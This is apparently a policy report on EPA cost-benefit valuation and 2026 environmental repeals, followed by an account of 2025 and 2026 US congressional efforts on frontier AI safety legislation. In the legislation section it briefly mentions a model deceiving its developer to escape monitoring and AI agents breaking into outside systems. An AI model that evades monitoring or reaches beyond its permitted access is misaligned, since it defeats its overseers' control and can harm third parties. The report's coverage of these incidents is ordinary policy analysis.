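*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) explains that this value is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. It is not a judgment of what a person is worth. Economists infer it from surveys and from choices such as taking a safer job or buying a safer car. If 100,000 people will pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death among them, so the value is $10 million.

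EPA's own figures have been close to that. In 2024 it said that a stricter particle standard would prevent up to 4,500 deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032, or about $10 million per death prevented.

In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 of a region's adults die each year, and a rule lowers the average particle level by one microgram per cubic meter of air. If each microgram raises the death rate by 0.6 percent, the rule prevents about 60 deaths a year, a benefit of $600 million at $10 million per death. At a cost of $200 million a year, the rule would pass a cost-benefit test even if nobody could put a dollar value on reducing the pollutant it was written to control.

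### Why one limit cuts several pollutants

If a limit on carbon dioxide leads a company to burn less coal, its plants also emit less sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which form fine particles in the air. Mercury limits also reduce particle pollution, mainly because the equipment that captures toxic metals captures other particles too. However, reducing air pollution doesn't always reduce carbon dioxide. A sulfur scrubber doesn't lower a coal plant's carbon dioxide emissions, and can slightly increase them because it uses energy.

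A rule's side effects have sometimes mattered more than its stated aim. Most of the estimated benefit of the acid-rain program, for example, came from better human health, not from healthier lakes and forests. Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2020) note in *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that nobody fully anticipated this, because much of the evidence that fine particles kill people was published later. The health benefits are the best reason to call the program a success, but they can't have done much to win votes for it.

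Something similar had happened with gasoline. In 1973 EPA required filling stations to sell unleaded fuel because lead ruined catalytic converters, which car makers were installing to reduce carbon monoxide. The rule also reduced lead in the air, and EPA later set a separate limit for airborne lead.

Congress has occasionally made a co-benefit an official aim of a law. It created fuel-economy standards in 1975 to save oil and added the goal of reducing greenhouse gases in 2007. After such a change, an agency no longer has to defend the benefit as a side effect.

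### The mercury rule and Michigan v. EPA

The 1990 amendments required EPA to limit toxic pollutants from many industries but treated power plants separately. Legislators expected the acid-rain provisions to reduce the plants' toxic emissions as a side effect, though nobody knew by how much. They told EPA to study the remaining danger and to regulate the plants only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary".

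EPA made that finding and issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in December 2011. It estimated the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. The Harvard Law Review's *Environmental Law Leading Case* puts the total quantified benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion a year, nearly all from reducing pollutants other than mercury.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $9.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
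| Quantified benefits of less mercury | $4 million | $6 million |
| All quantified benefits | $37 billion | $90 billion |
| Net result counting only mercury | −$9.596 billion | −$9.594 billion |
| Net result counting everything | +$27.4 billion | +$80.4 billion |

The rule cost at least 1,600 times the value assigned to its mercury reductions. But that value covered only one harm, IQ loss among children whose mothers had eaten freshwater fish caught by recreational anglers. Aldy and colleagues point out that economists have only recently developed ways to value mercury's effects, whereas they had long experience valuing those of fine particles.

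EPA did not base its finding on these numbers. It argued that it should decide whether to regulate power plants based on the danger alone, and that it could consider cost later, when it set the limits. Twenty-three states and many industry groups sued. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with EPA, but the Supreme Court reversed 5–4 in *Michigan v. EPA* in June 2015. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency deciding whether a rule is "appropriate" has to consider the cost.

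In *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether EPA could count the benefits of reducing particle pollution. Scalia compared the $9.6 billion cost only with the $4 million to $6 million in benefits from reducing mercury, and Legal Planet's *MATS Rules Declared Invalid in Michigan v. EPA, 5-4* (2015) described him as highly dismissive of the other benefits. But Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court Holds Unlawful EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*, a law firm alert, noted that the Court had neither prescribed a method of weighing costs nor limited EPA to the benefits of reducing toxic pollutants.

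The limits stayed in force while EPA reconsidered, and many plants had already installed the equipment. In 2016 the Obama administration considered the cost and again found the rule appropriate. The Trump administration withdrew that finding in May 2020 but kept the limits. According to Aldy and colleagues, the reversal depended entirely on leaving out the benefits of fewer fine particles. The Biden administration restored the finding in 2023. NRDC's *How EPA Rollbacks Will Cost Us* reports that the second Trump administration has since weakened the limits on mercury from power plants.

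### How often co-benefits decided the result

The mercury rule was an extreme case, but many other rules also depended on co-benefits. Aldy and colleagues, six economists who had already criticized the 2020 reversal, set out to count them, starting from the White House budget office's lists of major rules (those with an economic impact of at least $100 million a year). EPA issued 58 major rules under the Clean Air Act between 1997 and 2019, and it put a dollar value on at least some of the benefits for 48 of them.

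For each of the 48 rules, the paper usually took EPA's estimates for a single year after the rule had taken full effect and averaged the high and low figures. It then used the text of the rule and the law behind it to identify the pollutant EPA was targeting, which sometimes required judgment. A 1998 rule, for example, limited nitrogen oxides to reduce the ozone that drifts across state lines. The paper treated ozone as the target and fine particles as a co-benefit, although both reductions came from the same cut in emissions.

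Co-benefits made up 46 percent of the average rule's benefits, and fine particles accounted for 96 percent of all co-benefits. All 16 rules that targeted fine particles had benefits above their costs even without counting co-benefits, but 79 percent of the rules on toxic pollutants did not.

The targeted benefits alone exceeded the costs for 24 of the 48 rules. Co-benefits seem to have turned a loss into a gain for about 19 more, or 40 percent of all the rules. The remaining five had costs above their benefits even with everything counted, so the economists slightly overstate the case when they conclude that co-benefits were pivotal for all 24 rules in the second half.

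The figures also reflect which benefits EPA could easily measure. Once its analysts had shown that a rule's benefits exceeded its costs, they had little reason to spend more time and money valuing the rest. Some rules that appear to depend on co-benefits might have passed the cost-benefit test without them if EPA had put a dollar value on all the other benefits.

### Should co-benefits count?

Aldy and colleagues argue that a co-benefit is a benefit like any other. A person who avoids a fatal heart attack is equally well off whether the rule that prevented it targeted mercury or soot. Congress lowered the national speed limit to 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel, and an analysis that ignored the resulting fall in road deaths would have missed an important benefit. By the same principle, agencies should also count unwanted side effects. EPA did so in 2010, when it counted the extra carbon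 dioxide emissions it expected from powering equipment to reduce toxic pollution from cement plants.

Under White House guidance from 2003, agencies are also supposed to include both good and bad side effects in their analyses. The first Trump administration followed this guidance selectively. It left particle benefits out of the mercury finding, and in 2019 it published an extra table that excluded them for a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. But it counted changes in traffic deaths and congestion when it loosened greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2020. It also proposed dropping separate methane limits for oil and gas sites because limits on other gases already reduced methane as a side effect.

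The lawyer C. Boyden Gray argued in 2015 that other EPA rules already require the reductions in particles and ozone, so counting them again for a climate rule inflates its benefits. This can happen, particularly under a cap with tradable allowances. Suppose a group of plants emits 100,000 tons of sulfur dioxide, exactly what its cap allows, and a new carbon rule makes one plant cut its sulfur dioxide by 10,000 tons. If that plant sells its spare allowances to others that then emit 10,000 tons more, the total does not change and the carbon rule has no co-benefit. If the group were emitting only 60,000 tons before the rule, the other plants would have no use for the spare allowances, and the whole reduction would be a co-benefit.

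A new rule should be compared with what would happen under existing ones, as EPA's guidelines require. For example, the 1990 cap on sulfur dioxide was no longer likely to cancel out further reductions once emissions had fallen well below it.

Susan Dudley, who had led White House reviews of regulations under George W. Bush, argued in 2012 that if the benefits of fewer particles were real, EPA could get them at lower cost by regulating particles directly. Aldy and colleagues reply that a direct rule would usually reduce the pollutant that the original rule targeted by a smaller amount.

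Which rule is better depends on how much the mercury reduction is worth. Suppose a mercury rule costs $100 million and brings $120 million in benefits from fewer particles, while a rule aimed directly at particles would bring the same particle benefits for $80 million and leave mercury unchanged. The direct rule has a net benefit of $40 million. The mercury rule has a net benefit of $20 million plus the value of the mercury reduction, so it is the better choice if that reduction is worth more than $20 million.

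Dudley's argument is therefore strong when applied to the 2011 rule if one accepts the tiny official value for reducing mercury, and weaker if much of the harm was still unmeasured. It also assumes that EPA would adopt a direct rule on fine particles, but in April 2020, three weeks before it withdrew the mercury finding, EPA proposed not to tighten the national standard for them.

Dudley also objected that EPA was trying to reduce particles under a law Congress had written for toxic pollutants. Under the Act's main program for particles, EPA sets a national standard and each state decides how to meet it. A toxics rule can impose similar limits on every plant in the country, which leaves the states less choice.

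This argument is about what Congress allowed, so showing that a rule saves lives does not answer it. Aldy and colleagues cite a legal review which found that federal courts have typically favored considering a rule's side effects. They also note that EPA cannot freely replace a rule on one pollutant with a rule on another, because most Clean Air Act rules need a specific basis in the statute. That requirement makes Dudley's direct alternative harder to adopt, but it also explains why critics object when EPA justifies a rule on grounds outside that basis.

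### EPA stops valuing the health benefits

In January 2026 EPA issued a rule on new gas turbines, expected to raise costs for only about three turbines a year. In the rule's economic analysis, EPA (2026) announced a much larger change. It would stop putting a dollar value on reductions in fine particles and ozone until it was confident enough in its models, though it would still estimate the change in emissions.

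The agency said its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It criticized in particular a shortcut that valued each ton of avoided pollution at one national average, although a ton released near a city does more harm than one released in an empty area. It also questioned whether to count health gains in places that already met the national air standards, which it said people widely understood as the line between clean and unacceptable air.

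Hubbell and Krupnick, of the research institute Resources for the Future, reject these arguments. Hubbell once led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating health benefits, so he is partly defending his own work. They say that EPA had reported ranges and tested its assumptions for decades, and that panels of outside scientists had repeatedly approved its methods. Cost forecasts are uncertain too, but the turbine analysis discussed that uncertainty only briefly and still put dollar figures on the costs.

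The two economists also say that a national standard is a policy choice and does not mark a level below which the air is harmless. When EPA set the standard for fine particles at 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024, it said that studies continued to find a link between particles and deaths with no safe threshold, but that the evidence was less certain below about 8 micrograms. That uncertainty is a good reason to publish a wide range rather than no figure. Without a figure, an official has to compare dollars of cost with tons of pollution and may in practice treat the health benefits as zero.

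EPA did not need Congress to make this change, and *Michigan v. EPA* may not prevent it. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush and works at the law firm Bracewell, told NPR that agencies must consider costs and benefits but that the courts have not required any particular method (Bracewell 2026). But Congress wrote the 1990 cap on sulfur dioxide into the statute, so the cap remains law whatever value EPA places on the deaths it prevents.

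### The repeals of February and September 2026

In 2009, EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger the public. This "endangerment finding" required the agency to limit those gases from new vehicles and supported later rules for other sources. On February 12, 2026, EPA withdrew the finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The repeal took effect on April 20.

Jones (2026) reported in *EPA Emissions Repeal* that EPA claimed savings of more than $1.3 trillion. The campaign group Environmental Defense Fund reported in *Trump EPA Rule Places No Value on Americans’ Health and Well-Being* that it found only one reference to "health" in the agency's analysis. The group estimated up to 58,000 premature deaths.

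EPA's legal case rests on reading the Clean Air Act's section on vehicles to cover only local and regional pollution. *Overturning the Endangerment Finding Threatens Americans’ Health, Wealth, and Security*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that this argument does not challenge the science behind the 2009 endangerment finding. NRDC sued within days. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, notes that the Supreme Court has rejected some of EPA's methods of cutting greenhouse gases but has never shown interest in eliminating the finding, and that Congress has built on EPA's authority in later laws.

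On September 14 EPA repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants. The rules would have required coal plants to eliminate nearly all their carbon dioxide emissions by 2039 or shut down, and would have capped emissions from new gas plants. Utilities and Republican-led states had sued to block the rules, arguing that they were unachievable. EPA estimated that the repeal would save about $310 billion. At the same time, it proposed to remove the remaining greenhouse gas limits for power plants, arguing that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to set them.

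### An estimate of the lost health benefits

In *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published by Resources for the Future in November 2026, Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell estimated the health effects that EPA had left out. They found that the rollbacks would cause an estimated 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, or about 5,000 a year. Most of the harm would fall on the Midwest and East. They valued the lost health benefits at about $780 billion.

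The three researchers used models of the car market and the power grid to predict emissions with and without the rollbacks. Their baseline already included the repeal of parts of the Inflation Reduction Act and of a federal plan to limit pollution that crosses state lines, and it assumed that electricity demand would keep rising. The 95,000 deaths are therefore in addition to any that those changes cause. If data centers grow more slowly than expected, power plants may burn less fuel and the estimates could change, so the team also planned to publish results for lower demand.

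The death toll includes one rollback that EPA has announced but not completed, which would weaken limits on soot and smog-forming gases from cars. The researchers attribute the $780 billion to repealing the standards for vehicles and power plants, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same policies.

For power plants, the estimated health losses are more than double the savings that EPA claims. On that estimate, a repeal that the agency presents as a gain of $310 billion is a net loss of at least that much, even without counting climate damage. The estimate depends on methods that EPA abandoned in January, and Hubbell is one of their main defenders. Resources for the Future is also publicizing the results with the American Lung Association, which is suing EPA over the repeal. But independent panels have reviewed the methods many times, and EPA has not offered a competing estimate of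 the deaths.

### The lawsuits over power plants

Health and environmental groups, including the American Lung Association, sued over the repeal on September 17. A coalition of 21 states and four cities, led by New York, followed on October 1 (Plumer, 2026, *States Sue Over Trump's Repeal of Climate Rules for Power Plants*). Both cases are in the D.C. Circuit, which had not ruled by November 3 (Jones, 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*). The repeal was due to take effect on November 16.

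The health groups argue that EPA removed limits the Act requires without replacing them. Because this argument is about what the statute requires, the judges could decide it without considering any health estimate. The groups also argue that EPA discounted the harm from higher emissions, which gives the judges a reason to look at the deaths missing from EPA's analysis.

Plumer notes that if the courts accept EPA's view of its authority, future administrations might be unable to set similar limits. In that case, a later EPA could decide on its own to put a dollar value on avoided deaths again, but it would need a new law from Congress to use that value to justify a carbon limit for power plants.

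## AI safety provisions in the packages of 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted no binding safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators had put AI provisions into a budget reconciliation bill, two long, comprehensive drafts and the annual defense bill. The first of these provisions, in the reconciliation bill, would have reduced regulation.

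### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

The tax and spending bill that the House passed in May 2025 would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republicans wanted the bill for its tax cuts, and the moratorium was a small addition. It was the opposite of a risk-reduction measure because it would have suspended state laws without putting federal safety rules in their place.

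A plain ban on state AI laws would have broken the Byrd rule because it does not change federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on broadband grants. The bill would offer states $500 million in new money, and a state that took any of it would have to suspend its AI laws. The parliamentarian asked Cruz to make clear that the condition did not apply to the already-funded $42 billion broadband program. That made the moratorium much weaker, because a state could keep its laws by refusing only the new money, an average of $10 million per state.

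Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if those laws did not burden AI systems too heavily. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and moved to delete the whole provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to delete it, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state and federal AI proposals.

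The margin of the vote to delete the moratorium overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted against his own provision once it was sure to lose. The 1998 vote against the tobacco companies' liability cap was similarly misleading. But the moratorium had few defenders, and Republicans could drop it without endangering the tax cuts. It also offered states only broadband money, whereas in the refrigerant deal of 2020 they had given up a little authority in exchange for a national limit.

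### Three AI provisions under the Byrd rule

Suppose senators want to put three AI safety measures in a reconciliation bill: $300 million over three years for a federal testing center, a requirement that large developers publish a safety plan, and authority for the Commerce Department to block the release of a dangerous model.

The center's funding could pass because it changes federal spending directly and ends within the years the bill covers. It also falls within the jurisdiction of the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the department that would run the center, but the budget resolution would have to give that committee room to spend. The bill would also have to provide the money itself. Many bills only "authorize" a sum, which does not change the budget because a later spending law has to provide the money.

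The duty to publish a plan would fail, because it is a command to private companies and any fines would be incidental to it. The sponsors could instead offer a subsidy, such as a tax credit for computing equipment, to developers that publish a safety plan. That has a reasonable chance because it is voluntary, but this also means a wealthy developer could decline the subsidy and publish nothing.

Lawmakers could also try a charge like the one on methane. Suppose six large developers each owed $50 million a year unless they had an audited plan. The government would collect $100 million a year if four of them complied, and nothing if all six did. The parliamentarian might well regard such a charge as a fine.

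The power to block a release would almost certainly fail under reconciliation rules, and it is hard to see how the sponsors could rewrite it to comply. They could attach a license fee, but in 2025 the parliamentarian rejected a fee for faster environmental reviews because the provision also changed people's right to sue. Banning a product is at least as large a change. A simple majority could therefore fund tests of dangerous models through reconciliation, but letting the government block a release based on the results would need 60 votes.

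### Blackburn's draft and the White House framework

Blackburn then drafted a national framework herself, the 291-page TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she released in March 2026. It combines rules on child safety and copyright with a program for evaluating advanced AI systems.

The parts on children and copyright are the most likely to win votes. The Senate passed Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act by 91–3 in 2024, and musicians and publishers wanted protection from AI companies that use their work. Parents and performers are also far easier to organize than people worried about a disaster that has not happened. But the House never voted on the children's bill, so even a popular measure may not help others pass both chambers. The copyright provisions also create opponents, because AI companies that could accept safety tests might fight hard against paying for training data. Additions to the McCain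 tobacco bill similarly gave senators more reasons to object without securing their votes.

The White House published its own legislative framework the same month. The framework also recommended protections for children and creators, but it recommended that Congress override state laws on AI development and not create a new AI regulator. Those last two recommendations left little room for binding rules on catastrophic risk.

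Neither document has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a December survey of the main proposals, counted three serious frontier AI bills, and Blackburn's was not among them.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. In the draft's central trade, large developers would accept federal safety duties, and states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years.

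Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the draft defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack that injured 40 people and did $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold. State laws with similar thresholds count only harm from a single incident, but FPF notes that the draft lacks that limit. Six attacks that each killed ten people might therefore qualify under the draft but not under the state laws.

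The strictest duties would apply to companies that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They would have to:

- publish a plan explaining how they judge and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally;
- hire a licensed independent auditor to check their compliance every six months;
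- report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger.

The maximum fine was $1 million per day of violation. A company that went without an auditor for 30 days could owe $30 million, which is 6 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered but 0.3 percent for one with $10 billion in revenue.

Most of these duties came from frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, but the sponsors changed some of the wording. Their definition of a safety incident was broader than the states' definitions because it did not require that anyone had been harmed, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. New York and Illinois also required incident reports within 72 hours.

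The rest of the package included benefits for other groups, such as grants for AI education, 60 days' notice of mass layoffs caused substantially by AI, and a ten-year renewal of a law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability.

### Objections from safety groups, industry and states

Safety groups liked the duties but objected to the preemption of state law. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but said the states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

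The draft would have left states free to regulate how companies offer and use AI, so most rules on children's chatbots would probably have survived. This weakens Steinhauser's point. However, FPF warns that a state law requiring changes to a model's training might count as regulating development, and the courts would have to decide.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the education and workforce provisions but called the audits "aggressive" and worried about trade secrets. The additions won the draft some goodwill from industry but did not persuade industry to accept the main safety duty.

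States had the most to lose from the draft, which let their attorneys general enforce the new federal standards but would have kept states from writing stricter ones. They kept legislating anyway, and by October Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that California also set up its own systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors.

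The closest precedent is the menu-labeling deal of 2009, in which restaurant chains accepted a national rule to escape differing local ones. That rule was permanent, but this draft would have ended the federal AI center's authority after three years. The center was to license the auditors, and the first audits could have come as late as a year after enactment. Developers might therefore have faced only about two years of supervised audits in return for three years without state rules.

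### The bills blocked in September

In September several senators tried to pass safety measures without a package. John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had cosponsored the refrigerant law, proposed requiring a company-controlled "kill switch" for AI models. He said that any broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably afterward, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

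Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which avoids the 60-vote requirement but allows any one senator to stop a bill. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Bolt (2026) reported this with approval in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. On September 29 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried the same procedure for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. In 2004 opponents of a tobacco bill had let it pass the Senate by unanimous consent because they expected the House to ignore it, but Paul and Cruz did not take that risk with the AI bills.

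AI bills moved no faster through the ordinary legislative process. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills since the start of the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bipartisan talks in the Senate also stalled that month, as Everett and Gold (2026) first reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Public alarm was high after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and AI agents broke into outside systems in several incidents. The alarm led senators to propose bills, but there was no deadline to force a vote.

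On September 29, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leading AI companies, which promised internal controls and outside auditors. He had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. The White House has since told the companies to hire the auditors by December 31. The accord gives the public some of what the June draft would have required, but it takes no authority from the states and sets no fines for companies that break it.

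### Chip controls in the defense bill

The AI measures closest to passing at the start of December were limits on exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Their main purpose is to keep China from catching up with the United States, not to make AI models safer. They still restrict who can build the most powerful systems, and tracking the chips' location could help a government enforce later limits on training.

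According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills in the annual defense authorization:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in other countries, and give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips.
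- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching rules.

The defense bill is a strong vehicle for other measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose consent the sponsors of the chip measures needed. He gave it on December 3, shortly before a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Scott had never before signaled support for the measures, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). John Barrasso had similarly held up the refrigerant law as a committee chair before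 letting it into a year-end package.

Chip companies would bear most of the cost. Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the previous quarter. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip equipment, gets about a fifth of its revenue from China. Negotiators softened one rule so that ASML and similar companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them.

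A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, had failed a year earlier, when Nvidia, with support from the White House, persuaded negotiators to remove it from the 2025 defense bill. House leaders also considered using that bill to revive the moratorium on state AI laws, but gave up. In 2026, Nvidia was weakened by a scandal over chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. By November 12, Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing agreement on chip limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). But the sponsors had begun well before the scandal. In July, Chow (2026) described their plan to use the defense bill in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By the time of the scandal, they had finished writing their measures and had a larger bill to attach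 them to.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to sign a defense bill containing almost anything because he wants money for the military and the Iran war (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)). That is slightly overstated, since Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and it became law only because two-thirds of each chamber overrode him. In the same report, Steinhauser put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent. Steinhauser wants them to pass, but the estimate may be low now that Scott has agreed.

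Leaders had not published the final text by December 4. The health measures of December 2024 had also cleared their committees, but leaders dropped most of them two days after releasing the bill.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though the two are still talking. Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

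| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Status on December 4 | Revised bill, not law | New bill, not law | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a new model | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Needs approval first | Must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |

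FRONTIER is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other rules would not take effect for 18 months.

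None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the sponsors have withdrawn the main offer in the June draft. They have not yet replaced it with anything that industry or reluctant Republicans want, and no one has attached the bills to a must-pass package.

MONITOR's approval requirement resembles FDA's review of new tobacco products, which has on average taken far longer than the law allows. A similar delay would seriously burden AI developers, and the pressure it created might lead a regulator to approve models too quickly. But only a few companies build frontier models, so a new regulator would not face millions of applications.

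### The votes after the midterms

From January 2027, a safety bill that all 56 Senate Democrats support will still need four Republican votes for cloture. Democrats will have a House majority of at least 259–173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so they can pass a bill there without Republican votes.

A veto is much harder to overcome. An override would need the vote of every Democrat, 11 Republican senators and, if Democrats end up with 259 House seats, 31 Republican representatives. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Reconciliation would remove the need for cloture, but the president could still veto the bill, and it would leave out most of the safety rules. The sponsors therefore need either Trump's consent or a bill he is unwilling to veto.

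Republicans control the Senate until January. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, that some Democrats feared Republicans would use these weeks to push through their own AI bill. One candidate was a bill that the majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they seemed far from agreement. Republicans would need seven Democrats to end a filibuster, and few Democrats have a reason to settle now when they will have nine more seats in a month.

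Democrats also have to decide who will write a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take subjects away from them. Without a special committee, a package covering models, children, copyright and jobs would need the consent of several committees, any of which could remove its part or delay the rest.

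### Should catastrophic risks share a bill with child safety or jobs?

Obernolte and Trahan chose to combine the subjects. Trahan presented the June draft as a way to protect workers and hold the most powerful AI systems to account, and both sponsors argued that AI policy will last only if the two parties write it together. The argument for adding child safety resembles the one that worked for tobacco in 2009, when a law promoted as protection for children gave the FDA authority over all cigarettes.

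Many advocates want a broad alliance but are wary of the trades that come with a broad bill. On September 16 a coalition asked Senate leaders for independent audits and mandatory safety standards set by the government, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The coalition called these the "minimum threshold" for any federal framework and listed more rules on children's chatbots among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". The signers include groups concerned with catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as well as Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The family groups were thus willing to put frontier standards first. The coalition did not ask for everything in one bill, and it warned Congress not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

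That warning points to the main danger of a package for these groups. If a bill combines popular rules for children with preemption of state law and a weak safety plan, legislators may find it hard to vote no, and states would lose the power to pass stronger rules on catastrophic risk. The groups could oppose such a bill, but they would have to explain why they opposed a bill that protects children.

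Others dislike attaching AI rules to unrelated bills. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, called for a "clean" defense bill and argued that the chip controls would damage an American industry. The chip bills had been public for months and had strong opponents, so the usual complaint that nobody has time to study riders is weak here.

Polls show that voters care about AI. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. A poll commissioned by Transformer, the publication that compared the three frontier bills, found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. Neither result shows whether people would like a catastrophic-risk rule more or less if it came with child safety or job training, and the experiments on climate packages gave conflicting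 answers to the equivalent question. The NBC result also covers data centers, so some of those voters may have been thinking about their electric bills. Congress could address that concern with a law on power prices that doesn't regulate AI models.
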